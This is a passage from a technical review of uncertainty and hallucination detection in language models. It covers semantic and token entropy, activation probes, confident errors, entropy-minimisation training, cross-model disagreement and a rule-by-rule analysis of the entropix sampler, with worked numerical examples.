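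Bouchard and Chauhan compared the best multi-sample score with the best single-pass score on six benchmarks, measuring F1 for identifying correct answers. They used answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro and 15 extra samples per question. The multi-sample score had the higher F1 on every benchmark, by 0.01 to 0.07. On questions typed into Google, semantic entropy had an F1 of 0.57, and the probability of the answer's least likely token had an F1 of 0.56. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, but Villani and colleagues also found that single-pass scores nearly match multi-sample ones.

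The benefit of grouping also depends on the dataset. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the entailment step, compares semantic entropy with predictive entropy, its counterpart without grouping. On biomedical questions, grouping raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.842. On the other four datasets, the gain was only 0.006 to 0.031, about the size of the reported uncertainty in each figure.

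The most direct comparison with token entropy is in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025). In long texts, they scored each name, date or citation by its highest token entropy and checked whether it was false. For trivia questions, they scored only the words that gave the answer, and for mathematics, they scored the whole solution by its highest token entropy. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

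| Test set | Token entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Token entropy, 70B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.604 |
| Trivia | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.842 | 0.810 |
| Mathematics | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.793 |

Token entropy matches or beats semantic entropy everywhere except in mathematics. The scoring rule probably explains much of this pattern. It covers only the words that state the answer, which leaves out tokens such as "The" and "is", where most of the variation in wording occurs. A mathematical solution has no short span that states the answer, so its highest token entropy may come from a harmless choice of phrase. Gabriel and Wang's results for the first content-bearing token fit this explanation. Measuring token entropy only where the answer is stated can provide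 much of the benefit of grouping by meaning, with far less computation.

Tokens that state facts are hard to identify during generation. Obeso and colleagues had another model mark the names and dates after the text was complete, but a sampler has to choose each token without such marks.

### Which uncertainty more knowledge would remove

Semantic entropy doesn't show why a model is uncertain about a meaning. OATML doesn't try to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, although the score is meant to detect missing knowledge. This classification follows the convention of the ensemble formula, which assigns a single model's own entropy to the aleatoric term.

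Ahdritz and colleagues addressed the question for single tokens by using a larger model to label them. Their small model was LLaMA 7B, and the larger ones had 30 billion and 65 billion parameters. All the models were run on Wikipedia articles too new to be in their training data. The researchers kept the tokens at which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labelled a token knowable if the larger model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, and "aleatoric-like" if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's. They discarded the tokens in between.

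They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the small model's internal activations, to predict the label. The probe's input did not include the larger model's output. To rule out shortcuts, the researchers balanced the two classes and made each preceding token equally common in both, since entropy tends to be high after a full stop regardless of topic.

The probe's AUROC was 0.94 with labels from the 30-billion-parameter model and 0.93 with labels from the 65-billion one. Within this narrow band, entropy alone was close to guessing, and an ensemble of fourteen fine-tuned versions of the small model's last layer reached at most 0.71. Without further training, the Wikipedia probe scored 0.79 to 0.88 on code, European Parliament proceedings and Stack Exchange posts, which suggests that it had learned more than the patterns of one kind of text.

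A small synthetic experiment suggests how a model could learn to represent the difference. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on coded questions with single-bit answers. The first bit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or random each time. On questions it had not memorised, the model initially gave each answer a probability of about 50%, for both types. When the prompt included the same question with an answer, the model adopted that answer if the question was the fixed type and ignored it if the question was the random type. Distinguishing the two types helps a model predict the next token, so it can learn to do this from ordinary training.

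The results weaken as the test gets closer to normal use. With a single cut-off at 1 bit, and without discarding tokens of middling entropy, the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.83. In ordinary text, knowable tokens are also rare among the uncertain ones. Ahdritz and colleagues tried predicting the larger model's entropy directly on such unbalanced data. About 70% of the tokens that their best basic version flagged as knowable were in fact knowable, but it found only 14% of all knowable tokens.

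The larger model is also an imperfect substitute for the truth. Like the copies in an ensemble, both models may have failed to learn the same person's birthday, and the date then gets the same label as a free choice of adjective. Kalai and colleagues predict the most errors on rare facts like this, so the labels may be least reliable on the facts that models most often get wrong. The opposite mistake, labelling a choice of wording as a matter of fact, occurs when the larger model has memorised a passage and gives every word a high probability, including words the writer could have chosen differently.

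The experiment also did not measure hallucination. It used text from existing documents, and nobody checked whether the larger model's confident predictions were true. If the larger model had learned a misconception, the method would label the small model's uncertainty about it as a lack of knowledge.

### Probes trained to find false statements

Semantic entropy probes estimate semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass, without generating five to ten answers, according to a short survey in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes perform competitively but less well than sampling.

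Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect false names, dates and citations. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each item on the web, and they counted an item as false if the search contradicted it or found too little information. A linear probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87 on long factual and medical answers, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for token entropy. On long factual answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe caught 65% of the false items and token entropy caught 30%, with each set to flag 10% of the true items. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model already produces.

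The labels are not fully reliable. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling process found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as false. The process also counts an item as false if there is too little information about it online, so a probe could score well partly by recognising obscure names. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, because the same probes reached 0.85 and 0.86 on mathematics, which has no obscure names.

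Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts. This is inconvenient because short answers are much easier to label.

Obeso and colleagues also used a stronger probe, which slightly changes the model itself, to monitor Llama 3.3 70B on short factual questions. They replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Accuracy on the attempted questions rose as the threshold became stricter. However, even though the probe is a much better detector than entropy, a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

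### Adjusting token scores for meaning

Two of the scores in the test on ChatGPT's biographies use token probabilities but also account for meaning, and neither requires extra answers or a probe.

Shifting Attention to Relevance, a method from Duan and colleagues, starts from the observation that some tokens carry little of an answer's meaning. Semantic entropy only partly solves this problem, because, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge, the probabilities of unimportant words still affect it too much. The relevance method weights each token's surprisal sᵢ by rᵢ, a second model's measure of how much the meaning changes without the token:

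score = Σ rᵢ sᵢ / Σ rᵢ

Suppose a model answers "It's Paris" in three tokens with surprisals of 3, 0.1 and 0.1 bits. The first is high only because the model could have started with "Paris" instead. The mean surprisal is 1.07 bits. If the tokens' relevance weights are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the weighted score is 0.25 bits, which better reflects the model's confidence in Paris.

This kind of weighting filters out uncertainty about filler words, but it doesn't help with "Sweden has beautiful lakes." Removing "lakes" changes the meaning a great deal, so the word keeps a high weight and its surprisal of 4.3 bits still looks like a warning.

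Claim-Conditioned Probability, from Fadeeva and colleagues, looks at the alternatives to each word instead. A second model sorts the most probable alternatives into those that preserve the meaning of the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The method ignores the last kind, which would begin a different claim, and calculates

word confidence = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

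The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of its word confidences. Suppose that after "Vänern is the largest lake in", "Finland" has a probability of 0.05 and "Sweden" 0.65, and the rest is on words such as "the" that don't contradict either. The confidence in "Finland" is its share of the probability on the two countries, 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. Suppose "lakes" also has a probability of 0.05 after "Sweden has beautiful". The alternatives "cities" and "landscapes" don't contradict it, so the confidence in "lakes" is 0.05/0.05, or 1. In principle, this distinguishes the factual error from the choice of wording, as a reader would.

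In the biography test, however, Claim-Conditioned Probability did no better than plain entropy, while relevance weighting clearly did better. The test was hard for Claim-Conditioned Probability because the scoring was done on single words and phrases rather than whole claims. The method also relies on the second model to classify correctly whether two words contradict each other in context. Both methods are harder to use in a sampler, because they depend on the sentence's meaning and the sentence is still incomplete when the sampler selects the next token.

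## False answers given with low entropy

Every score described so far works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. This third assumption fails whenever a model gives a false answer a probability close to 1. Adjusting for wording, as semantic entropy does, doesn't help then.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may give a confident wrong answer because it learned something false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for cases where a model can answer a question correctly but gives a confident wrong answer after a harmless change to the prompt.

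To test its knowledge, each model first answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and questions people had typed into Google from Natural Questions. It answered every question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5, with three solved examples in the prompt. The model counted as knowing the answer only if all six attempts matched the reference exactly.

The researchers then put the same questions in new prompts. One prompt imitates a child asking for help. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that Bob only needs to pass. An answer counted as an error if the correct answer didn't appear in its first ten tokens. The researchers discarded synonyms, near matches and other doubtful cases, which removed 10% to 45% of the errors.

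The six models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that the child prompt led to errors on 2% to 7% of the trivia questions a model knew and 6% to 17% of the Google questions. For example, instruction-tuned Llama could answer that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but with the child prompt it answered hydrogen gas, and the first token of that answer had a probability of 0.98.

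Some of the published examples are doubtful. Asked for the term for the number of species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but was marked wrong because the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another model was marked wrong for naming Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, though she played the role in the 2018 remake. Such cases seem uncommon. In a follow-up paper, *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues checked 40 errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct.

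The follow-up also used more ordinary prompts, such as plain requests for help. These led to errors on 4% to 5% of known trivia questions and 7% to 11% of known Google questions, and prompts that asked for truthful answers did no better. Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". However, the new prompts contained only one solved example, compared with three in the knowledge test, which may explain some of the errors.

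To check that the models really had the knowledge, the researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for correct and wrong answers, then added it to the activations while the model was answering. On trivia, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had passed in the knowledge test, but only 5% to 7% of those on questions it had always failed. The adjustment adds no outside information, so it should work better where the model already has the answer. The result therefore supports the knowledge test.

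### How often these errors are confident

Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (skipping words such as "The" and "is"), the gap between that probability and that of the second most likely token, and semantic entropy over ten samples. None of these is token entropy, but token entropy must be low when the top probability is high enough. If one token in a vocabulary of 128,256 has a probability of 0.98, the entropy can't exceed 0.48 bits.

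For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. They counted an error on the confident side as a confident error. The table shows confident errors as a share of all errors on known questions in the follow-up, averaged over groups of ordinary prompts.

| Model | TriviaQA, first-token probability | Google questions, first-token probability | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | Google questions, semantic entropy |
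|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.6% | 39.6% | 11.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.4% | 28.7% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 27.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 28.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% |

Across all models and measures, the share ranged from 9% to 43%. But "confident" is relative to each model's threshold, so Gemma's answer "species richness" counted as confident with a first-token probability of only 0.31. Absolute probabilities are easier to interpret. About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of instruction-tuned Mistral's had at least 0.9. This fits the evidence that post-training often harms calibration. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more.

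Confident errors also tend to recur across prompts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, when confidence was measured by first-token probability, the sets of confident errors from the child prompt and the Alice and Bob prompt overlapped by 18% to 36%. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 13%.

The 9% to 43% is a share of the errors on questions the model knew, not of all hallucinations. Base Mistral always answered 15,493 of the trivia questions correctly and always failed 7,650. With an ordinary prompt, it made errors on about 5% of the questions it knew, or roughly 765. About 135 of those errors were confident, which is under 2% of all its wrong answers. The model may also have been confident on many of the 7,650 questions it failed, but the study did not measure certainty there. The study shows that a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows, but not how many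 hallucinations are confident overall.

A model can hallucinate even when it assigns substantial probability to the correct answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found this in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by the instruction-tuned versions. The share rose with model size. Entropy can still warn of these errors when the probability is split between the right answer and a wrong one.

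### The limit on any entropy threshold

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Entropy is below 0.1 bits for 50 of the 200 wrong answers and 480 of the 800 correct ones. The table shows what different entropy thresholds would catch.

| Flag answers with entropy above | Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Correct answers flagged (of 800) | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
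| 2 bits | 80 | 40 | 13.6% |
| 1 bit | 120 | 120 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 bits | 150 | 320 | 9.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 bit to 0.1 bits flags 200 more correct answers but barely reduces the error rate among the unflagged answers. The last 50 wrong answers have the same low entropy as most of the correct ones, so catching them would require flagging nearly every answer. The AUROC is still about 0.75 if answers between two neighbouring thresholds count as ties, so a detector can have a respectable AUROC and miss a quarter of the errors at any usable threshold.

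Even when entropy is low, small differences in it can still carry information. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.29 bits when one alternative has the remaining probability and 0.78 bits when 1,000 alternatives share it equally. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested detectors on answers with a probability of at least 0.95. Entropy separated correct answers from hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.69 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.73 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Checking whether repeated samples agreed was close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52. More than 68% of one group of errors by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples, so the samples mostly agreed on the wrong answer.

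Simhi and colleagues likewise found that measuring the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors. The probability of the first token and the average surprisal of sampled answers missed fewer, but still a notable share. In the follow-up, detectors based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. This comparison is partly circular, since the researchers used certainty to select the confident errors. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations did better on confident errors, and training them on extra examples of these errors improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%.

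### Falsehoods in the training text and the prompt

Some low-entropy errors are common misconceptions that the model learned from its training text. A probe of the model's activations may miss such errors too. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, and only indirectly whether what it recalls is true. Standard detectors fail on one class of hallucinations, whose activations largely overlap with those for correct answers. Another class is easier to detect because its activations form distinct clusters.

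A false statement in the prompt can have the same effect as one in the training text. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who the US president was. With no added text, the model's most likely next token was "Joe", the start of an outdated answer. The five logits they report imply a probability of about 98% for "Joe" and an entropy of 0.14 bits. When the prompt stated that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the most likely token became "Ol", the start of the false name. The entropy fell below 0.0001 bits, so the false answer looked more certain than the outdated one.

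Zhou and colleagues then tested this on 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages. A version of GPT-4.1 rewrote the passages to include plausible falsehoods. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times with the true passage, the false one or none, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer matched the reference. With the false passages, the models got many questions wrong in nearly every attempt.

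Such an answer is false but faithful to the supplied text, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the labelling rule. In either case, low entropy shows only that the text determines the model's answer. A search tool that retrieves an unreliable page can therefore lower the entropy and make the answer worse.

### Training a model only to lower its entropy

Training can also produce confidence directly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to have lower entropy on their own answers, without using any information about which answers were right.

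In one version, they minimised the token entropy of sampled solutions directly. With entropy and surprisal in nats, the effect of a token's logit on entropy is

∂H/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(sᵢ − H)

Lowering the entropy therefore means raising the logits of tokens whose surprisal is below the entropy and reducing the others. In the interest-rate example, only "raise" has a surprisal below the entropy, so training would raise its logit and lower those of the other two, whatever the Bank of Canada did. Another version used low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning.

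Agarwal and colleagues trained one model with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 mathematics prompts and another on 25,000 coding prompts. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two coding tests. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods that reward correct answers.

| Training | Labels in training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
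| Minimising token entropy directly | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding low token entropy | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |

Rewarding low entropy worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. However, the researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop the reinforcement learning, so the procedure may still have relied on labels.

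These gains are possible because a model can already favour the right answer without choosing it every time. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, so random sampling is right 40% of the time. If training moves all the probability to the leading answer, the model is always right and its entropy is zero. But if a wrong answer leads with 40% and the right one has 30%, the same training reduces both accuracy and entropy to zero.

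Agarwal and colleagues say the method works best when confidence already tracks correctness. On mathematics, the average score of instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 19.6 to between 19.9 and 20.5, while RLOO, which used labels, raised it to 25.6. They suggest that Llama lacked some of the reasoning skills Qwen already had, which made its confidence less reliable. Qwen also gained almost nothing on a test of predicting individual people's values, where its score went from 65.9 to at most 66.3.

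The training supplied no facts or correct answers, yet it could make a model put nearly all its probability on the outputs it already rated most likely. Low entropy may therefore reflect the training more than the model's knowledge, and a threshold chosen before such training would flag far fewer answers afterwards. The accuracy scores don't show whether the remaining entropy could still separate right answers from wrong ones.

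Agarwal and colleagues also reduced entropy during generation, without training. At each step, they adjusted the logits to lower the entropy, but not below a set minimum, and then sampled a token. The adjustment did not change which token was most probable. The mathematics average rose from 40.5 to 42.0 for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.6 to 21.7 for Llama. Lowering the temperature until the entropy fell to a set fraction of its original value raised the averages further, to 43.3 and 23.1. These results suggest that an uncertain model can sometimes do better when its most probable tokens are made even more probable.

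### Comparing answers from different models

When one model repeats the same error, another model may still disagree with it. Hamidieh and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with those of a small group of models of similar size in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). They measure how far the answers differ in meaning and treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. They then add the model's disagreement with itself across repeated samples to get a score they call total uncertainty.

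For example, when Simhi and colleagues asked instruction-tuned Mistral who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a first-token probability of 0.99. If it gave this answer in all ten samples, its semantic entropy would be zero. If two of five models always answer "J.K. Rowling" and three always answer "Scholastic", the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Each model's own entropy is zero, so the ensemble formula counts all 0.97 bits as disagreement between models.

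The earlier ensembles consisted of copies trained on the same data, so the copies can share the same gaps. Hamidieh and colleagues found that choosing models from different companies was the simplest way to get a useful variety of answers. According to MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, they tested the combined score on ten tasks, including question answering, summarisation, translation and mathematics. The combined score identified unreliable answers better than either part alone, and often needed fewer queries than repeated sampling. Disagreement between models worked best on questions with one correct answer and could do worse on open-ended tasks, where two good answers may differ.

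The *HACK* experiments help explain why comparing models works. On questions that both models in a pair knew, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%. If the two models make similar numbers of errors, the second also goes wrong on about 17% to 28% of the questions that the first gets wrong, so it would usually give the right answer and expose the error. A second model is less likely to expose a common misconception, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

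This comparison would be impractical for a sampler to make at every token, because it would have to run several models at once, and models from different companies usually divide text into different tokens. The comparison is more practical once an answer is complete.

### The size of the logits

Another response is to use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Entropy can't distinguish two tokens with logits of 2 each from two with logits of 30 each. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the size of the logits as a measure of how much evidence the model has. Five heads in ten coin tosses and 500 in 1,000 both suggest a probability of 50%, but the longer series is much stronger evidence.

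Their method, LogTokU, uses the K largest logits, a₁ to a_K, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the form that Zhou and colleagues use, it gives two scores for each token:

data uncertainty = −Σ (aₖ/a₀) [ψ(aₖ + 1) − ψ(a₀ + 1)]

model uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

where a₀ is the sum of the K logits and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. Data uncertainty is high when the evidence is spread over several tokens. Model uncertainty is high when there is little evidence in total. Two logits of 2 give a model uncertainty of 2/6, or 0.33, and two logits of 30 give 2/62, or 0.03. In principle, this could separate a model that knows many suitable words from one that knows nothing about the subject.

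One problem with this interpretation is that the usual training loss ignores the overall level of the logits. If yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for the others, the gradient of the loss with respect to logit i is pᵢ − yᵢ. These gradients add up to zero, so the loss does not directly push the level up when the model has more evidence. In the president example without added text, the five logits give a model uncertainty of 0.045. Subtracting 10 from every logit and counting negative values as zero raises the uncertainty to 0.074, although the model would write the same text. The level might still be higher on familiar subjects, but only experiments can show whether it is.

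Zhou and colleagues compared LogTokU with the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They counted an answer as correct if its meaning matched the reference. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 9B | Average log-probability | 0.597 | 0.774 | 0.757 |
| Fanar 9B | LogTokU | 0.541 | 0.683 | 0.666 |
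| Qwen2.5 7B | Average log-probability | 0.591 | 0.774 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LogTokU | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Average log-probability | 0.545 | 0.806 | 0.683 |
| Gemma 3 12B | LogTokU | 0.790 | 0.611 | 0.791 |

LogTokU did better in only three of the nine cases. Two of these were on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, so the level of the logits may help with some confident errors. But LogTokU's results vary too much between models to be reliable. Probes on the models' activations were steadier. One that averaged the activations of several tokens scored between 0.70 and 0.83 in all nine cases.

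Misleading text in the prompt also defeats this measure. In the president example, the false claim about "Oliver Trump" reduces model uncertainty from 0.045 to 0.033. Across their questions, Zhou and colleagues found that model uncertainty at the most confident tokens tended to fall when a false passage turned mostly correct answers into mostly wrong ones.

Raw logits are even harder to get from commercial models than log-probabilities. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proposes training a smaller open model to reproduce a closed model's answers and using the open model's logits as evidence of the closed model's uncertainty. As with other stand-in models, these logits reflect the open model's confidence, not the closed model's.

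## How the entropix sampler works

Entropix uses entropy and varentropy to choose a sampling method at every token. A developer who goes by xjdr released the code in autumn 2024, and it soon got the nickname "Shrek sampler". Durner reports in *Entropy-based "Shrek Sampling"* that other programmers were adapting it to new hardware and models within days.

### What the project set out to do

The *Entropix* README gives the project's goal as "context aware sampling" that would simulate something like the reasoning of o1, a model OpenAI had released that September. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before answering. Entropix involves no training. Kellogg's October 2024 blog post *What is entropix doing?* describes it as taking existing models, "the really tiny ones", and replacing only the sampler. The README's instructions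 use Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

This can work only if small models can reason better than they usually do. Kellogg (2024), in *Why is entropix important?*, applies the same idea to false statements, arguing that a model hallucinates because it reaches an uncertain position and the sampler makes it continue anyway. This would make hallucination "a behavior issue, not a knowledge issue". That is plausible for a sum the model could work through instead of guessing. But if someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a sampler can't supply it. At most, it can lead the model to write that it doesn't know.

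### Chain-of-thought decoding

The repository's subtitle is "Entropy Based Sampling and Parallel CoT Decoding", where CoT stands for chain of thought. The second half resembles the name of chain-of-thought decoding, a method Wang and Zhou (2024) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*. They observed that when a model's most probable answer is hasty and wrong, a correct answer with its working often appears among the less probable continuations.

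Their method takes the k most probable first tokens, for example ten, and continues each of them greedily to produce k complete responses. It then compares how confident the model is in the final answer of each response:

confidence = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Here n is the number of tokens in the final answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in that answer.

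Suppose a ticket costs £4, a programme costs £3 more than the ticket, and the question is what they cost together. The most probable first token might be "7", the price of the programme alone. If "7" has a probability of 0.5 and the next candidate 0.3, the confidence is 0.2. A response that starts with "The" might instead calculate that the programme costs £7 and the total is £11. By then "11" might have a probability of 0.95 and the next candidate 0.02, which gives a confidence of 0.93, so the method chooses £11.

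Chain-of-thought decoding judges each of k candidate first tokens by generating a continuation from it, which takes about k times the computation of a single response. The October 2024 version of entropix instead picks one token at each position and generates only one continuation.

### The October 2024 rules

The sampler calculates the entropy and varentropy of the next-token distribution, then applies one of five rules. The blog walk-through *Entropix* quotes these rules from the sampler's version for PyTorch, a machine learning library.

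| Entropy | Varentropy | Name of the rule | What the sampler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | Argmax | Takes the most probable token |
| Below 5 | Above 5 | Branch | Draws one token at an adjusted temperature, from a list that is usually longer |
| Above 3 | Below 0.1 | Insert CoT or pause token | Inserts a fixed token meant to prompt reflection |
| Above 5 | Above 5 | Resample | Draws one token at a temperature of 2 or more, with a lower top-p |
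| Any other combination | | Adaptive | Draws five candidates and keeps the one with the best score |

No distribution can meet the conditions of two rows at once, so the order of the rules makes no difference.

The quoted rules give no unit for the thresholds, and the unit can change which rule applies. In the run by Ahmed and colleagues on the Declaration of Independence, the mean entropy was 1.70 nats and the mean varentropy was 3.46 nats squared. A position with these values would come under the adaptive rule if the thresholds were in nats. If the thresholds were in bits, the same values would be about 2.45 bits and 7.2 bits squared, which would trigger "branch". The examples below use bits and also give the result in nats where the difference matters.

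The argmax rule applies only when entropy and varentropy are both below 0.1, which is stricter than it looks. If the leading token has only one alternative, its probability must be at least about 99.9% to meet both limits. At 99%, the varentropy is still 0.44. The adaptive rule therefore handles many tokens that a reader would consider obvious.

The reflection rule inserts token number 2564, regardless of the model's own candidates. If the last token is already number 2564, the sampler instead draws an ordinary token at an adjusted temperature. This check covers only the last token, so the sampler can insert the same token again two positions later. The inserted token becomes part of the text, and what the model writes next depends on how text containing that token usually continued in training, so nothing forces the model to reflect.

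The adaptive rule draws five candidate tokens for the same position. According to the walk-through, it scores them using entropy, varentropy and information about attention. These measures are identical for all five candidates because they come from one distribution, so the scores can differ only if they also include something specific to each candidate, such as the token's own probability.

If the score favours the more probable token, the adaptive rule behaves almost like greedy choice. The rule applies to the interest-rate example, which has an entropy of 1.30 and a varentropy of 0.66. Ordinary sampling produces "raise" 60% of the time. With five draws at temperature 1, the sampler would choose "raise" if it came up at least once, which would happen 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, of the time, so the text would show almost none of the model's uncertainty about interest rates.

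### How attention changes the settings

Three of the rules also use measures of attention. In a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, each layer contains several attention heads. Each head gives the tokens so far weights that sum to 1, and a token's weight determines how much the head draws on it.

Southbridge Research's *Entropixplained* lists attention entropy and agreement among the measures entropix uses. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight. It is zero if a head puts all its weight on one token and 3 bits if it divides its weight equally among eight. Agreement measures whether different heads attend to the same tokens. The rules also use attention varentropy, which measures variation in attention, and interaction strength, which, judging by its name, reflects how large the attention scores are.

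These measures change the settings after the sampler has chosen a rule using only entropy and varentropy. In the table, "start" is the temperature, top-k or top-p value that the user set.

| Rule | Temperature | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | start × (1.2 + 0.3 × interaction strength), at most 1.5 | top-k: start × (1.5 − 0.5 × agreement), at least 5 |
| Insert token, if the last token was the same one | start × (1.3 + 0.2 × attention entropy), at most 1.5 | None |
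| Resample | start × (2 + 0.5 × attention varentropy), at least 2 | top-p: start − 0.2 × attention entropy, at least 0.5 |

If the user sets a temperature of 0.7, "branch" raises it to 0.84 when the interaction strength is zero, and to the cap of 1.5 once the interaction strength reaches about 3.1. "Resample" always uses a temperature of at least 2, so even a user who chose a temperature near zero to get predictable output would get highly random draws wherever the sampler resamples.

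The lower top-p in the resample rule partly offsets the high temperature by removing more of the unlikely tokens. Top-p starts at 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 when attention entropy is 2. If the code measures attention entropy in bits, a head reaches that value when it divides its weight equally among only four tokens. The maximum possible attention entropy grows with the length of the text, since there are more tokens to attend to, so the rule could behave differently late in a long answer even if the model were no more uncertain about the next token.

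Getting the attention measures right is difficult in practice. A developer who adapted entropix for a speech-generating model writes in the documentation page *sampler.py* that obtaining the right attention scores is "pretty much a dark art", because they don't correspond exactly to the scores from a standard implementation of Llama.

### A sentence traced through the rules

Suppose someone again asks who designed a bridge the model has no information about. The model answers, "The bridge was designed by Halvorsen." The probabilities below are made up.

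| Next token | Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Varentropy (bits²) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" | 80%, with 1,024 others sharing 20% equally | 2.72 | 23.04 | Branch |
| "was" | 50%, with one alternative | 1 | 0 | Adaptive |
| "designed" | 95%, with one alternative | 0.29 | 0.86 | Adaptive |
| "by" | 99.99%, with one alternative | 0.0015 | 0.018 | Argmax |
| "Hal" | 32 beginnings of surnames, equally likely | 5 | 0 | Insert token |
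| "vor" | 95%, with one alternative | 0.29 | 0.86 | Adaptive |
| "sen" | 99%, with one alternative | 0.08 | 0.44 | Adaptive |

The rules work as intended at "Hal", the only position with a clear warning. The sampler interrupts the answer there, just before the model would invent a name. Measuring in nats does not change which rule applies at any position in the table.

However, this depends on the surnames being almost equally likely. If 16 of the 32 beginnings are each twice as likely as each of the other 16, the entropy is almost unchanged, at 4.92 bits, but the varentropy rises to 0.22. The adaptive rule then applies, and the sampler writes a surname even though the model has barely any more information about the bridge than before.

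Now suppose that one beginning has a probability of 30% and 1,000 others share the remaining 70% equally. The entropy is 7.86 bits and the varentropy 16.05, so the resample rule applies. A temperature of 2 replaces the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities with its square root, so the most likely beginning goes from 429 times as likely as each of the others to 21 times. When the model's best guess is poorly supported, the sampler therefore makes even less likely guesses more probable.

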